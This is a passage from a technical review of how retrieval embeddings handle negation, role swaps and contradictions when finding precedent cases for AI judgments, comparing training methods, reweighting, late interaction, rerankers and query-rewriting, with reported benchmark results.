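The precedents in the main study concerned commercial rules, which often contain explicit limits, such as two hours of play. A moral case may have no written rule to counter a misleading verdict, but a model's judgments about consent may also be harder to sway than its judgments about refunds. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) provides some evidence from a more serious setting, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The professional judges in the original experiment showed the opposite pattern. Following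 precedent may be correct in such an appeal, so the result shows that precedent influences the model, but not that the model follows the wrong precedents.

None of these studies tested moral cases in which a near-copy differs only in consent or intention, so the 15-point difference is a reason to test such cases but does not estimate the error rate on them.

### Deciding the stored cases again

Some opposite verdicts in a store are mistakes. To check for these, Yao and colleagues tested having a language model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the recorded verdict. The new verdict replaces the recorded one in the prompt.

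They built a store of 468 cases under the fictional policies and reversed up to half of the verdicts. A keyword search then retrieved three cases for each borderline request, nearly all of them near-copies of that request. DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 decided the retrieved cases again, either each in a separate call or after first screening them together.

When a quarter of the verdicts were reversed at random, the wrong verdicts shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 15.7 points on the planned measure. Deciding the cases again reduced this shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal, and the results were too uncertain to rule out no reduction. However, the planned measure also counted the effect of the checking model's own mistakes.

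An additional analysis measured only movement in the direction of the reversed verdicts:

| What DeepSeek saw | Errors at random | Errors in the highest-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| New decisions by the checking model | −2.0 to 5.9 points | 4.9 to 9.8 points |
| Facts without verdicts | 2.9 points | 16.7 points |

By this measure, the check removed most of the harm. It helped most when the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest, where errors did more than twice as much damage.

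The check can't solve the photo example, because the stored verdicts are correct. Rechecking the two near-copies with a model will confirm that posting the photo was acceptable, because the friend agreed in both. The check also leaves the similarity scores unchanged, so the vote is still 1.90 to 0.84 for the wrong answer.

Deciding the old case again leaves out the comparison with the new case that lawyers need to distinguish a precedent. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a study of legal reasoning by language models, describes two kinds of difference to look for. A factor that favoured the winning side in the old case, such as the friend's agreement, may be absent from the new one. A factor that favours the losing side, such as the friend's refusal, may appear only in the new case. The checking model can't find either kind because it never sees the new case.

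Software agents make a similar mistake when they reuse a correct record after one detail has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with an online service, then changed the service without telling the agents. In one example, they renamed a calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". Although the current description listed the new name, the agent reused the old one and created an event without participants.

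When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without earlier experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% with outdated experience. Agents with either kind of experience rarely searched the documentation before acting. The old record was correct for the old service, so checking it against that service would have found no error.

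## Training methods that make embeddings more sensitive

Opposite precedents would do less harm if the embedding placed them further from the new case. Some researchers retrain the encoder on examples it can get right only by accounting for the decisive word. Others leave the encoder unchanged and compare its vectors differently. Almost all of this work is about negation. Of the methods below, only the one Ralev and colleagues tested also trains on swapped roles.

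### Contradictions as hard negatives

Supervised SimCSE, from 2021, set the pattern for later methods. Besides a true sentence for each statement, its training data include a false one, which enters the loss as a hard negative, $h^-$:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

The larger a negative's share of the denominator, the harder training pushes it away. Suppose the paraphrase has a cosine of 0.8 with the original, the denial has 0.9, and the temperature is 0.05. If all other texts are far away, the denial makes up 88% of the denominator and the push is strong. Once the denial's cosine has fallen to 0.6, its share is below 2% and the push almost stops. By then the encoder passes the minimal-pair test for that sentence.

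An encoder trained on contradictions written by people may still fail on other sentences, because people who write a false sentence usually change more than one word. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is playing guitar", and an encoder can separate the two without learning anything about "not". Two projects in 2023 therefore trained encoders on minimal pairs, sentences that differ as little as possible. For one Jina model, the developers had GPT-3.5 negate sentences with as few changes as possible. NegMPNet is all-mpnet-base-v2 with further training on about 80,000 sentence pairs from negation datasets.

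Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested both models in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. NegMPNet ranked 18.1% of NevIR's pairs correctly, up from 8.1% before the extra training but still below chance. On ExcluIR, its score fell from 69.3% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Its training examples mostly add "not" to the main verb, which apparently didn't help with queries that use "besides" or "apart from".

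### Varied negations and hedges

Truong and colleagues built the HedgeTriple data set to cover more kinds of negation. They took 50,000 sentences from the Jina data and had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each. For "Ana agreed", these might be "Ana did not agree", "Nobody agreed", "Ana was unwilling" and "Ana refused". GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions, which make the same claim with less certainty, such as "Ana reportedly agreed".

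After discarding versions that had drifted too far from the original, Truong and colleagues had 31,000 sentences left. Each hedged version serves as a positive and each negated version as a hard negative, which gives eight combinations per sentence, or about 248,000 triples. They trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on these triples with a standard contrastive loss and called the result HedgeMPNet.

Before this training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. Afterwards the cosines were 0.39 and 0.85. Its cosine with a sentence saying there was not enough evidence fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

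The benchmark results show a large gain and a large loss. All three models in the table have the same starting point.

| Test | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance 25%) | 8.1% | 18.1% | 40.6% |
| ExcluIR (chance 50%) | 69.3% | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| Altered medical statements (rank correlation × 100) | 16.2 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| General search | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
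| Grouping texts by topic | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

Truong and colleagues describe HedgeMPNet's general performance as competitive. This is fair for its average score, but gains in classification offset losses elsewhere. The score for search, which a lookup of precedents relies on, fell by 17%.

They also trained versions on each half of the data, which showed that the loss in search performance comes from the generated negations. The starting model scored 48.5 on a smaller set of search tasks. Training with hedges but no generated negations gave a score of 48.8 but hardly improved NevIR. Training with the negations but no hedges raised NevIR to 35.7% and cut the search score to 30.9. Training with both raised NevIR to 40.6% and gave a search score of 34.6, so adding the hedges recovered a little of the loss.

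The hedges are a problem for moral cases because they teach the encoder that "Maya probably agreed to be filmed" means nearly the same as "Maya agreed to be filmed". Someone who films Maya knowing only that she probably agreed may be at fault. The hedging words that Truong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 also include "unlikely" and "doubtful", so a sentence that calls Maya's agreement doubtful would count as a positive. A training set for precedents would need to treat doubt about a deciding fact as a difference.

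### Training on the benchmarks, and what transfers

The most direct way to raise a NevIR score is to train on NevIR itself, which includes 948 training pairs. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that this raised the score of the single-vector encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 from 11.1% to about 50%. After the same training, the late-interaction model ColBERT scored about as well, and the cross-encoder MonoT5-base exceeded 70%.

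But the encoder became almost useless for search. Van den Elsen and colleagues tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, and the version with the best NevIR score had an MRR@10 of only 0.06. MRR@10 is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or 0 if the top ten results contain none. In one search, that version ranked documents about other famous people above those about the person in the query.

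Choosing the version with the best average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores, instead of the best NevIR score, gave 48.9% on NevIR, about one point less, and 0.20 on MS MARCO. MonoT5-base gained just as much on MS MARCO, rising from 0.16 to 0.30 with no loss on NevIR. Much of the damage therefore comes from training for too long.

Training the encoder on either NevIR or ExcluIR did not improve its score on the other. The same was true of ColBERT and of Mistral-7B, a language model used for reranking. Only MonoT5-base improved on both. Van den Elsen and colleagues say this is because of its size and because it processes the query and document together, but Mistral-7B is about 30 times larger and also processes them together. Training on both benchmarks at once gave the best or nearly the best result on each for every model.

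Data generated to cover many kinds of negation carried over better. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* reports results for the same encoder after 1, 6 and 20 passes over three sets of about 2,000 examples:

| Training data | NevIR after 1, 6 and 20 passes | MS MARCO after 1, 6 and 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 16%, 54%, 48% | 0.35, 0.17, 0.06 |
| Generated examples | 34%, 45%, 46% | 0.33, 0.07, 0.03 |
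| Both, mixed | 38%, 54%, 55% | 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 |

A single pass over the generated examples gave the best trade-off in the table between NevIR and ordinary search. The encoder reached 34% on NevIR, and its MS MARCO score was only slightly lower than after one pass over NevIR itself. More passes added 12 points on NevIR but made the encoder much worse at ordinary search.

The generated examples copy NevIR's format of two queries and two documents, so this transfer is easier than the one between NevIR and ExcluIR. HedgeMPNet is stronger evidence of transfer, because it was trained on single sentences that came from neither benchmark and still improved on both. Single-vector encoders can therefore learn something about negation that applies beyond the training set, at least if the examples are varied. Truong and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and report that their data also worked better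 than similar amounts of data from the older sets.

### Measuring where two embeddings differ

Cosine similarity gives one total for all dimensions, so it can't show whether two embeddings differ a little everywhere or a lot in a few places. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPARSECL*, used this difference to search for passages that contradict a given one. They reasoned that a contradiction should change a few dimensions and leave the rest nearly alone. To measure this, they subtract one embedding from the other and compute the Hoyer sparsity of the result:

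$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \dfrac{\|h_1-h_2\|_1}{\|h_1-h_2\|_2}}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the vector. The result is 1 if the embeddings differ in only one dimension and 0 if they differ by the same amount in every dimension.

Suppose one pair of normalised four-dimensional embeddings differs by (0.6, 0, 0, 0) and another pair by (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Both differences have length 0.6, so both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.82. But the Hoyer sparsity of the difference is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

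Ordinary encoders don't arrange contradictions this way. With bge-base-en-v1.5, the median Hoyer sparsity of the difference vectors was 0.212 for random pairs, 0.211 for paraphrases and 0.211 for contradictions. A vector of random, normally distributed entries in this model's 768 dimensions would also have a sparsity of about 0.21, so none of the three kinds of pair was noticeably sparser than chance.

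Xu and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to produce the pattern. They used SimCSE's loss but replaced cosine similarity with Hoyer sparsity and swapped the roles of the examples, so that the contradiction is the positive and the paraphrase is the hard negative. After training, the median Hoyer sparsity was 0.212 for random pairs, 0.281 for paraphrases and 0.632 for contradictions.

High sparsity alone does not guarantee that two passages are about the same thing, so the final score combines two encoders:

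$$F(p_1,p_2) = \cos\big(E(p_1),E(p_2)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Hoyer}\big(E_s(p_1),E_s(p_2)\big)$$

Here $E$ is an ordinary encoder and $E_s$ is the specially trained one. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ with validation data. To test their scoring method, they had GPT-4 write three paraphrases and three contradictions of passages from MS MARCO and from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection. They then searched for the contradictions of each paraphrase and measured the results with nDCG@10, which rises towards 1 as the right passages move up the first ten results. With bge-base-en-v1.5, adding the sparsity term raised nDCG@10 from 0.600 to 0.909 on MS MARCO and from 0.595 to 0.967 on HotpotQA.

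Training the same encoder to give contradictions a high cosine made it slightly worse than no training. Cosine similarity can't represent contradiction well, because two paraphrases that contradict the same passage don't contradict each other. If each has a cosine of 0.9 with the passage, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.62, so they would look like contradictions of each other too.

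A search for precedents should rank a near-copy with an opposite fact lower, whereas the method Xu and colleagues built ranks it higher. Subtracting their sparsity term instead of adding it might reverse this. They tried something similar when they removed false passages from a collection. They first added contradictions to HotpotQA, which then made up 44.3% of the search results. Deleting the three passages that most strongly contradicted each passage known to be true reduced that share to 2.0%.

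The method is less certain to catch a single "not", because GPT-4's contradictions change a lot at once. One turns ice hockey into a non-contact sport that people play on grass with a leather ball. Two stored cases also usually concern different people, so they don't contradict each other even when one person gave permission and the other refused. The encoder would therefore probably need training on cases.

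The ordinary encoder is unchanged, so normal search works as well as before. However, every text needs a second embedding, and scoring is slower because there was no fast index for Hoyer sparsity. Xu and colleagues first retrieved the 1,000 passages with the highest cosine similarity and then rescored those. In their measurements, a cross-encoder was at least 200 times slower than the vector calculations.

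### Giving some dimensions more weight

Cao improves the handling of negation without training the encoder at all. The method assumes that the embedding already records negation, but more strongly in some dimensions than in others. It needs triplets of a text $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negated version $N$, and works in four steps:

1. For each triplet and each dimension $k$, compute how much that dimension adds to the paraphrase's lead over the negation. With normalised embeddings $t$, $p$ and $n$, this is $v^k = t_k p_k - t_k n_k$. Added up over all dimensions, it gives $\cos(T,P) - \cos(T,N)$.
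2. Average $v^k$ over all triplets and divide by the largest average, so that the most helpful dimension has $\bar v^k = 1$.
3. Turn the averages into weights:

$$w^k = \frac{e^{a\,\bar v^k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} e^{a\,\bar v^j}}$$

4. Multiply every embedding by these weights, dimension by dimension, and compute the cosine as usual.

The number $a$ sets how strongly the weights differ, and Cao chose it using the training data. At $a = 0$ nothing changes. At $a = 2$, the most helpful dimension gets about 7 times the weight of one with no effect. Because the method applies the weights to both embeddings, that dimension counts about 55 times as much in the dot product.

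On the top band of the STS Benchmark, the eight general-purpose encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation in 81.9% of cases on average, up from 77.3%. The best of them, mxbai-embed-large-v1, rose from 83.6% to 89.3%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7.

The weights work best on the kind of negation they were computed from. On SemAntoNeg, which combines negations with antonyms, weights computed from the simple negations raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. With weights computed from just 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the encoders averaged 73.7% on the rest of the collection. Even gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which already scored 81.8%, improved to 87.4%.

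Reweighting can only stretch or shrink existing dimensions. If an encoder spreads information about "not" thinly across hundreds of dimensions that also hold other information, no set of weights can separate it. Cao also did not test search, so the one-point loss is weak evidence of how well reweighted embeddings would find documents. A program can avoid the risk of missing documents because of the weights by searching with the original vectors and applying the weights only to the candidates it finds, which requires no new embeddings.

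Kim and colleagues also leave the encoder unchanged. Their method, E-SENS, extracts the part of a query that names what the user doesn't want, embeds it separately, and subtracts each document's similarity to it from the document's original score. Subtracting more removes more unwanted documents but can also remove wanted ones. The method suits a request that excludes an airport, but it has no obvious use for one that includes "she said he could not", because the search should still return cases about reading diaries.

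### What general search loses

Ralev and colleagues tested how much this kind of training harms search performance. They trained four encoders on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of search questions with matching passages. They then trained the same encoders on these examples plus about 24,000 others, each with a hard negative almost identical to the original sentence. The negatives changed a negation, exchanged roles or attributes, or reversed a spatial relation, with about 8,000 examples of each type. The table shows average nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR, a set of small search benchmarks that the encoders had not been trained on.

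| Encoder | Questions only | With near-identical negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The right document also came first less often, by 12% to 13% for the small encoders and 44% for the larger one.

In return, negated sentences and sentences with reversed spatial relations moved clearly further from their originals. Role and attribute swaps improved least. Their average cosine fell, but many swapped sentences stayed as close to the original as before. A swap adds no new word to signal the change, so a model may need more examples to learn it. Dasgupta and colleagues used 40,000 examples to teach an older network about reversed comparisons.

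Ralev and colleagues see the losses as support for the geometric argument that one vector can't serve both purposes, but their training set-up may also have contributed. Both versions of each encoder trained for the same length of time, typically about four minutes. The new examples made up 19% of the mixture, so the encoder trained on it got fewer search questions. This might explain part of the 8% to 9% losses, but it could hardly explain a drop of 40%.

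A more serious problem is that each new example uses the original sentence as its own positive, so the encoder is never trained to keep a paraphrase close while moving the altered sentence away. It can lower the loss by responding to any change in wording, including harmless ones. This would hurt search, where a good document rarely repeats the words of the query. HedgeTriple and SimCSE use positives that differ from the original.

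The 40% figure comes from a single model, whose results varied far more between repeated runs with the new negatives than without them. The training may therefore have been unstable at the chosen settings. Ralev and colleagues did not vary the share of new examples or the training time, which would have helped to identify the cause.

Still, the loss also occurs with other mixtures. NegMPNet and HedgeMPNet, which were trained on different data from a different starting model, lost 16% and 17% of their search scores. The methods with little reported loss either stop training early and gain less, like the single pass over the generated negations, or keep the original encoder for ordinary search, like SparseCL and Cao's weights. None of these experiments produced a single embedding that handled negation much better without getting worse at search.

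### When fine detail crowds out the main subject

Search also got worse when researchers trained encoders to capture other details. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* calls this the granularity dilemma. A language model wrote two kinds of training query for each text: summaries or long questions about the whole text, and keywords for everything notable in it. The table shows search scores, out of 100, for a small BGE encoder trained on image captions. CapRetrieval tests details in captions, and the other two collections contain product titles and video titles.

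| Training queries | CapRetrieval | Products | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
| Summaries | 84.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Keywords | 88.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 91.8 | 60.2 | 65.2 |

Keyword training helped the encoder detect more details but made it worse at weighting them by importance. For a query about the second season of the television series *Alone* in Chinese, it could give too much weight to "season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to the title. This probably happened because the training treated every keyword as equally important.

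The same problem is harder with precedents. Details such as the day of the week or the color of a car seldom change the judgment in a case, but a refusal often does. An encoder trained to be sensitive to every detail would separate cases that deserve the same judgment. The training examples would have to show which differences change the judgment, as the groups of nearly identical claims in ETHICS do.

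### Generated negatives can backfire

Collections of real text contain few minimal pairs, so most of these methods have a language model write the hard negatives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, show that this can make an encoder worse. They trained a small Qwen3 model for search with 15 real hard negatives per query, then added three written by a language model. The scores are nDCG@10, out of 100.

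| Hard negatives | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Real and generated | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| CausalNeg | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

Adding generated negatives lowered three of the four scores. With generated negatives alone, the encoder scored almost zero on three of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the generated texts were vague or off the subject. The encoder also learned to recognise the language model's style. It could then reject a generated text by its style alone, regardless of whether the text answered the query, and this shortcut interfered with learning from the real negatives.

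CausalNeg has a language model list what a document must contain to answer the query, then write a document that fails on exactly one of those points. The model also sees real documents to imitate their style. During training, an extra loss term keeps the generated negatives from clustering at similarity scores that would reveal they were generated. On TriviaQA, leaving out either part reduced the improvement over real negatives from 2.3 points to less than one.

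Style could have affected some of the methods for negation as well. Xu and colleagues deleted the human-written originals from their collections because models could easily tell them apart from GPT-4's passages. In HedgeTriple, GPT-3.5 wrote both the positives and the negatives, so its style doesn't reveal which is which. Truong and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the hedges with positives from the older Jina data. Search performance fell the most with that version, perhaps partly because the positives and negatives could then be told apart by style.

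CausalNeg also shows that very similar negatives don't necessarily harm general search. Its negatives keep the subject and change one requirement, much as a near-copy of a case might change only the permission. But Zhang and colleagues tested it on ordinary questions, so its effect on sensitivity to negation and swapped roles is unknown.

### Starting from a model trained to reason

Developers build many recent encoders by adapting a language model, called the backbone, with contrastive training. A backbone that is better at reasoning might produce embeddings that reflect logic better. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of backbones. One model in each pair had received extra reasoning training through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check. Both models then received the same contrastive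 training.

The differences were tiny, ranging from −0.19 to +0.06 points on a broad multilingual benchmark and from −0.06 to +0.45 on BRIGHT's complex questions. Chan and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning had left the overall arrangement of the vectors largely intact, and that contrastive training made the two models of a pair even more alike.

These benchmarks don't test negation or roles separately, and the largest backbone had four billion parameters, so there could still be a benefit for minimal pairs. But the result fits the view that the contrastive training examples largely determine what an embedding distinguishes.

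### The methods side by side

The gains in the table come from different tests and can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | Failure addressed | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegMPNet | Simple negation | NevIR 8.1% to 18.1% | General search 43.1 to 36.1, and worse on exclusions |
| HedgeTriple | Four kinds of negation | NevIR 8.1% to 40.6% | General search 43.1 to 35.8, and doubt counts as agreement |
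| Training on NevIR | Negation in documents | NevIR 11.1% to about 50% | MS MARCO falls to 0.06, or 0.20 with a better stopping point; no transfer to ExcluIR |
| One pass over generated negations | Many kinds of negation | 34% on NevIR | MS MARCO at 0.33, a small loss |
| SparseCL | Finding contradictions | 0.600 to 0.909 on MS MARCO passages | A second embedding per text and slower scoring |
| Reweighting dimensions | Negation, with or without antonyms | Paraphrase ahead in 81.9% of cases, up from 77.3% | One point of correlation with human ratings; effect on search untested |
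| Near-identical negatives | Negation, roles and spatial relations | Clear for negation and spatial relations, weak for roles | General search down 8% to 9%, and 40% on one model |
| Keyword training | Missed details | CapRetrieval 78.9 to 88.6 | 6 to 8 points on product and video search |
| CausalNeg | Answers that fail on one point | 1.9 points on average in general search | A language model must write the negatives; effect on negation untested |

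## Checking and rewriting cases outside the embedding

Training an encoder to handle negation usually made it worse at general search. Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and uses the embedding only to gather a list of candidates, which a slower step then scores or reads again. Some methods also change the text before encoding it, by separating what the user wants to find from what they want to exclude or by rewriting every case in a standard form.

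### Matching token by token

The cheapest second step is late interaction. Its scoring rule, MaxSim, compares each token of the query $q$ with each token of the candidate $c$:

$$M_{ij} = \cos(q_i, c_j), \qquad \mathrm{MaxSim}(q,c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j M_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the number of query tokens, and the grid of values $M_{ij}$ is the token-similarity map. For each query token, MaxSim keeps only the best match in the candidate, regardless of its position.

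This rule can lose a role swap completely. Suppose every word has a fixed vector at right angles to the others. The map for "Lee hit Sam" against "Sam hit Lee" is then:

| | Sam | hit | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **hit** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sam** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest value in each row is 1, so MaxSim gives the swapped sentence a perfect score. A "not" that occurs only in the candidate doesn't lower the score, because no query token has to match it. If the "not" is in a ten-token query and its best match scores 0.3, the average is still 0.93 when the other nine tokens match perfectly. Contextual token vectors weaken these effects.

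The map still contains the word order. When two sentences have the same words in the same order, the high values run from the top left to the bottom right, but here they run the other way. Ralev and colleagues tested whether a small network could learn to recognise such patterns. An ordinary embedding search retrieved 100 candidates, and one of five scoring methods, which they call verifiers, then rescored them. The simplest averages the whole map. The others are MaxSim, a version of MaxSim that favours matches at similar positions, a small convolutional network and a small transformer.

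With the encoder fixed, MaxSim was the strongest and most consistent method for reranking ordinary search results. But on 5,964 pairs of sentences that differed in a negation, a swap or a spatial relation, it scored the altered sentences as nearly identical to the originals. The two small networks gave the altered sentences much lower scores. The transformer did best when Ralev and colleagues trained it together with the encoder, which also improved ordinary search the most.

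Ralev and colleagues report no scores for paraphrases alongside their results on altered sentences. A network that rejected every change of wording would do just as well on this test. Their network's task also differs from finding precedents. The network should accept a candidate only if it states the same thing as the query, so it should not match a case about Priya's letters with one about Ana's diary. A verifier for precedents would need training on pairs of different cases that share their deciding facts.

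Jayaram (2026) proves in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* that, for some collections of texts with up to $m$ vectors each, single vectors need at least $(\epsilon^2 m)^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ dimensions to reproduce all the MaxSim scores to within $\epsilon$. The exponent grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. Late interaction can therefore express similarities that a single vector of the same total size cannot. The theorem doesn't show that a trained model will use this capacity to represent a "not", and the results on the altered sentences suggest that MaxSim often doesn't.

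### Reading the query and the candidate together

The NevIR scores reported so far for cross-encoders and language models come from tests in which the model sees only the two documents in a pair. In a real search, those documents compete with many others.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Preference Is Not Position*. For each NevIR query, they pooled the results of an embedding search, a learned word-based search and BM25, then kept the pool fixed while they changed the ranking method. They evaluated 2,736 queries whose pools contained both passages of the pair. The starting order, called fusion, ranks passages by a weighted sum of the three search scores. A cross-encoder from the BGE family and the language model Qwen3-14B each rescored the top 20 passages of that order.

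| Ranking method | Right passage ahead of the other | Both queries of a pair correct | MRR of the right passage | Its average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 52.3% | 10.8% | 0.576 | 4.0 |
| Ranker trained only on the pairs | 56.6% | 21.2% | 0.306 | 92.3 |
| Same ranker, trained with other passages too | 54.5% | 15.0% | 0.586 | 3.6 |
| BGE cross-encoder on the top 20 | 69.8% | 43.4% | 0.740 | 3.0 |
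| Qwen3-14B on the top 20 | 77.5% | 59.0% | 0.751 | 3.1 |

MRR here covers the whole list, not just the top ten. The ranker in the second row, trained only on the two passages of each pair, put the right one ahead more often than fusion did, but it pushed both far down the list, to average ranks of 92 and 107. A program given the top 15 precedents would receive neither. Anyone who trains a reranker on minimal pairs of cases therefore also has to check where the right case ranks among all the others.

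Both text-reading models improved the order of the pair and the position of the right passage. The cross-encoder corrected 788 of fusion's errors but introduced 310 new ones, while Qwen corrected 753 and introduced only 65.

Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4 and gave both passages the same grade for 738 queries. The fusion order broke these ties and was right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the grades differed, the right passage had the higher one in 91.9% of cases. About 13 of Qwen's 77.5 percentage points therefore come from ties broken correctly by chance, and ties broken incorrectly account for 61% of its errors. In most ties, both passages had the top grade, which meant that the passage explicitly satisfied every condition in the query.

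Breaking ties by similarity is a poor choice in a search for precedents because it favours near-copies. The model could instead compare the tied cases directly. Bian and colleagues suggest this as a next step but didn't test it.

Qwen's better judgments took much more computing. On one graphics card, the BGE model scored 55,502 combinations of query and passage in about six minutes. Qwen, which generated reasoning before each grade, took about 6.5 hours for a similar number, although the two runs weren't set up for an exact comparison. On a smaller set of 371 queries, having Qwen grade only the top three passages instead of 20 reduced the number of correct preferences only from 280 to 274. That saving depends on both NevIR passages usually being near the top already, whereas a relevant precedent in different words may be much further down.

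Qwen might also have seen NevIR in its training data, because the benchmark has been public since 2023. Some labels are debatable. People reviewed a small part of the data, and in the 52 cases where they had a clear preference, they disagreed with the official label 5 times. The results still support Weller and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that cross-encoders are necessary for high precision on negation but don't guarantee it.

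### Taking the exclusion out of the query

When a query names something it doesn't want, the name itself attracts the wrong documents. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DEO*, have a language model split such a query into several short queries for what the user wants and several for what the user excludes. The encoder embeds all of them. The method then adjusts the vector of the original query, leaving the encoder and the stored documents unchanged, by taking 20 small steps that reduce

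$$L(u) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|u-p_i\|^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|u-n_j\|^2 + 0.2\,\|u-q\|^2$$

Here $q$ is the original vector, $u$ the adjusted one, and $p_i$ and $n_j$ are the vectors of the wanted and excluded parts. The terms pull $u$ towards the wanted parts, push it away from the excluded ones and keep it near the original. Setting the gradient to zero gives the exact minimum, with $\bar p$ and $\bar n$ as the two averages:

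$$u = q + 5(\bar p - \bar n)$$

The method moves the query towards what the user wants minus what the user excludes. At the minimum, this difference has five times the weight of the original query, which may be why results got worse when Lee and colleagues took more than 100 steps.

On NegConstraint, a benchmark of queries with exclusions, DEO raised nDCG@10 from 0.725 to 0.795 with the encoder BGE-M3. Splitting the query and merging the results, without adjusting the vector, reached only 0.742. On NevIR, the same encoder improved from 26.7% to 29.3%, and two others improved from 25.5% to 27.8% and from 15.7% to 18.9%. All three remain close to chance or below it. This would be expected, because DEO changes only the query, and the two documents of a pair still have almost the same vector.

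E-SENS changes the scores instead of the query vector. Kim and colleagues compute

$$S(d) = s(d,q) - \beta\,s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, rescaled for each query, $q_{\text{trap}}$ is the excluded part and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They tested it on the exclusion queries of ExcluIR and on 323 questions from another collection, BoolQuestions, that contain a "not". The table shows how often the wanted and unwanted documents appeared in the top five with text-embedding-3-large.

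| Penalty $\beta$ | ExcluIR: wanted | ExcluIR: unwanted | "Not" questions: wanted | "Not" questions: unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 25.9% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| 0.8 | 90.1% | 5.0% | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 83.1% | 3.5% | 69.0% | 9.6% |

With a penalty of 0.5, the figure for ExcluIR's unwanted documents falls from 88.6% to 25.9%, while the figure for wanted documents falls by one point. The same penalty barely affects the "not" questions. An excluded airport has its own pages, so subtracting similarity to its name mostly lowers the scores of those pages. With a simple negation, the wanted and unwanted texts are about the same thing, so the penalty lowers the scores of both.

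The diary case is also a simple negation, so the penalty would hardly help there. Even with exclusions, the penalty can lower the rank of a relevant document. Kim and colleagues found that this happened to answers that mentioned the excluded thing in passing, such as a film's page that listed an excluded actor.

### Separate checks for separate facts

A program can also check the deciding facts one by one. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, describe a semantic cache at PayPal, which reuses old answers to business questions. It uses embedding similarity only as an entry test. The stored question must then also pass separate checks on these points:

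- entities, such as the region, the measure and the time period
- intent, meaning whether the user wants a single figure, a comparison or a trend
- polarity, such as growth against decline
- freshness, for questions about "current" or "latest" figures

If any check fails, the system works out a new answer. "Intent" here means what a question asks for, not whether someone acted on purpose.

In a test with 200 questions, 54 paraphrased stored questions and 146 differed from stored questions in some important way. The system reused the right answer for 47 of the paraphrases and never reused a wrong one. All 146 differing questions had passed the similarity test, so similarity alone would have produced a wrong answer for each. Rathore and colleagues also report that each check caught errors the others missed, and that all the checks together took about 20 milliseconds.

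The perfect score on the 146 questions would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2% even if the questions were independent. They weren't, because Rathore and colleagues expanded them from 38 handwritten examples. The researchers also chose those examples to represent the errors that the checks should catch, so ordinary use may produce other errors.

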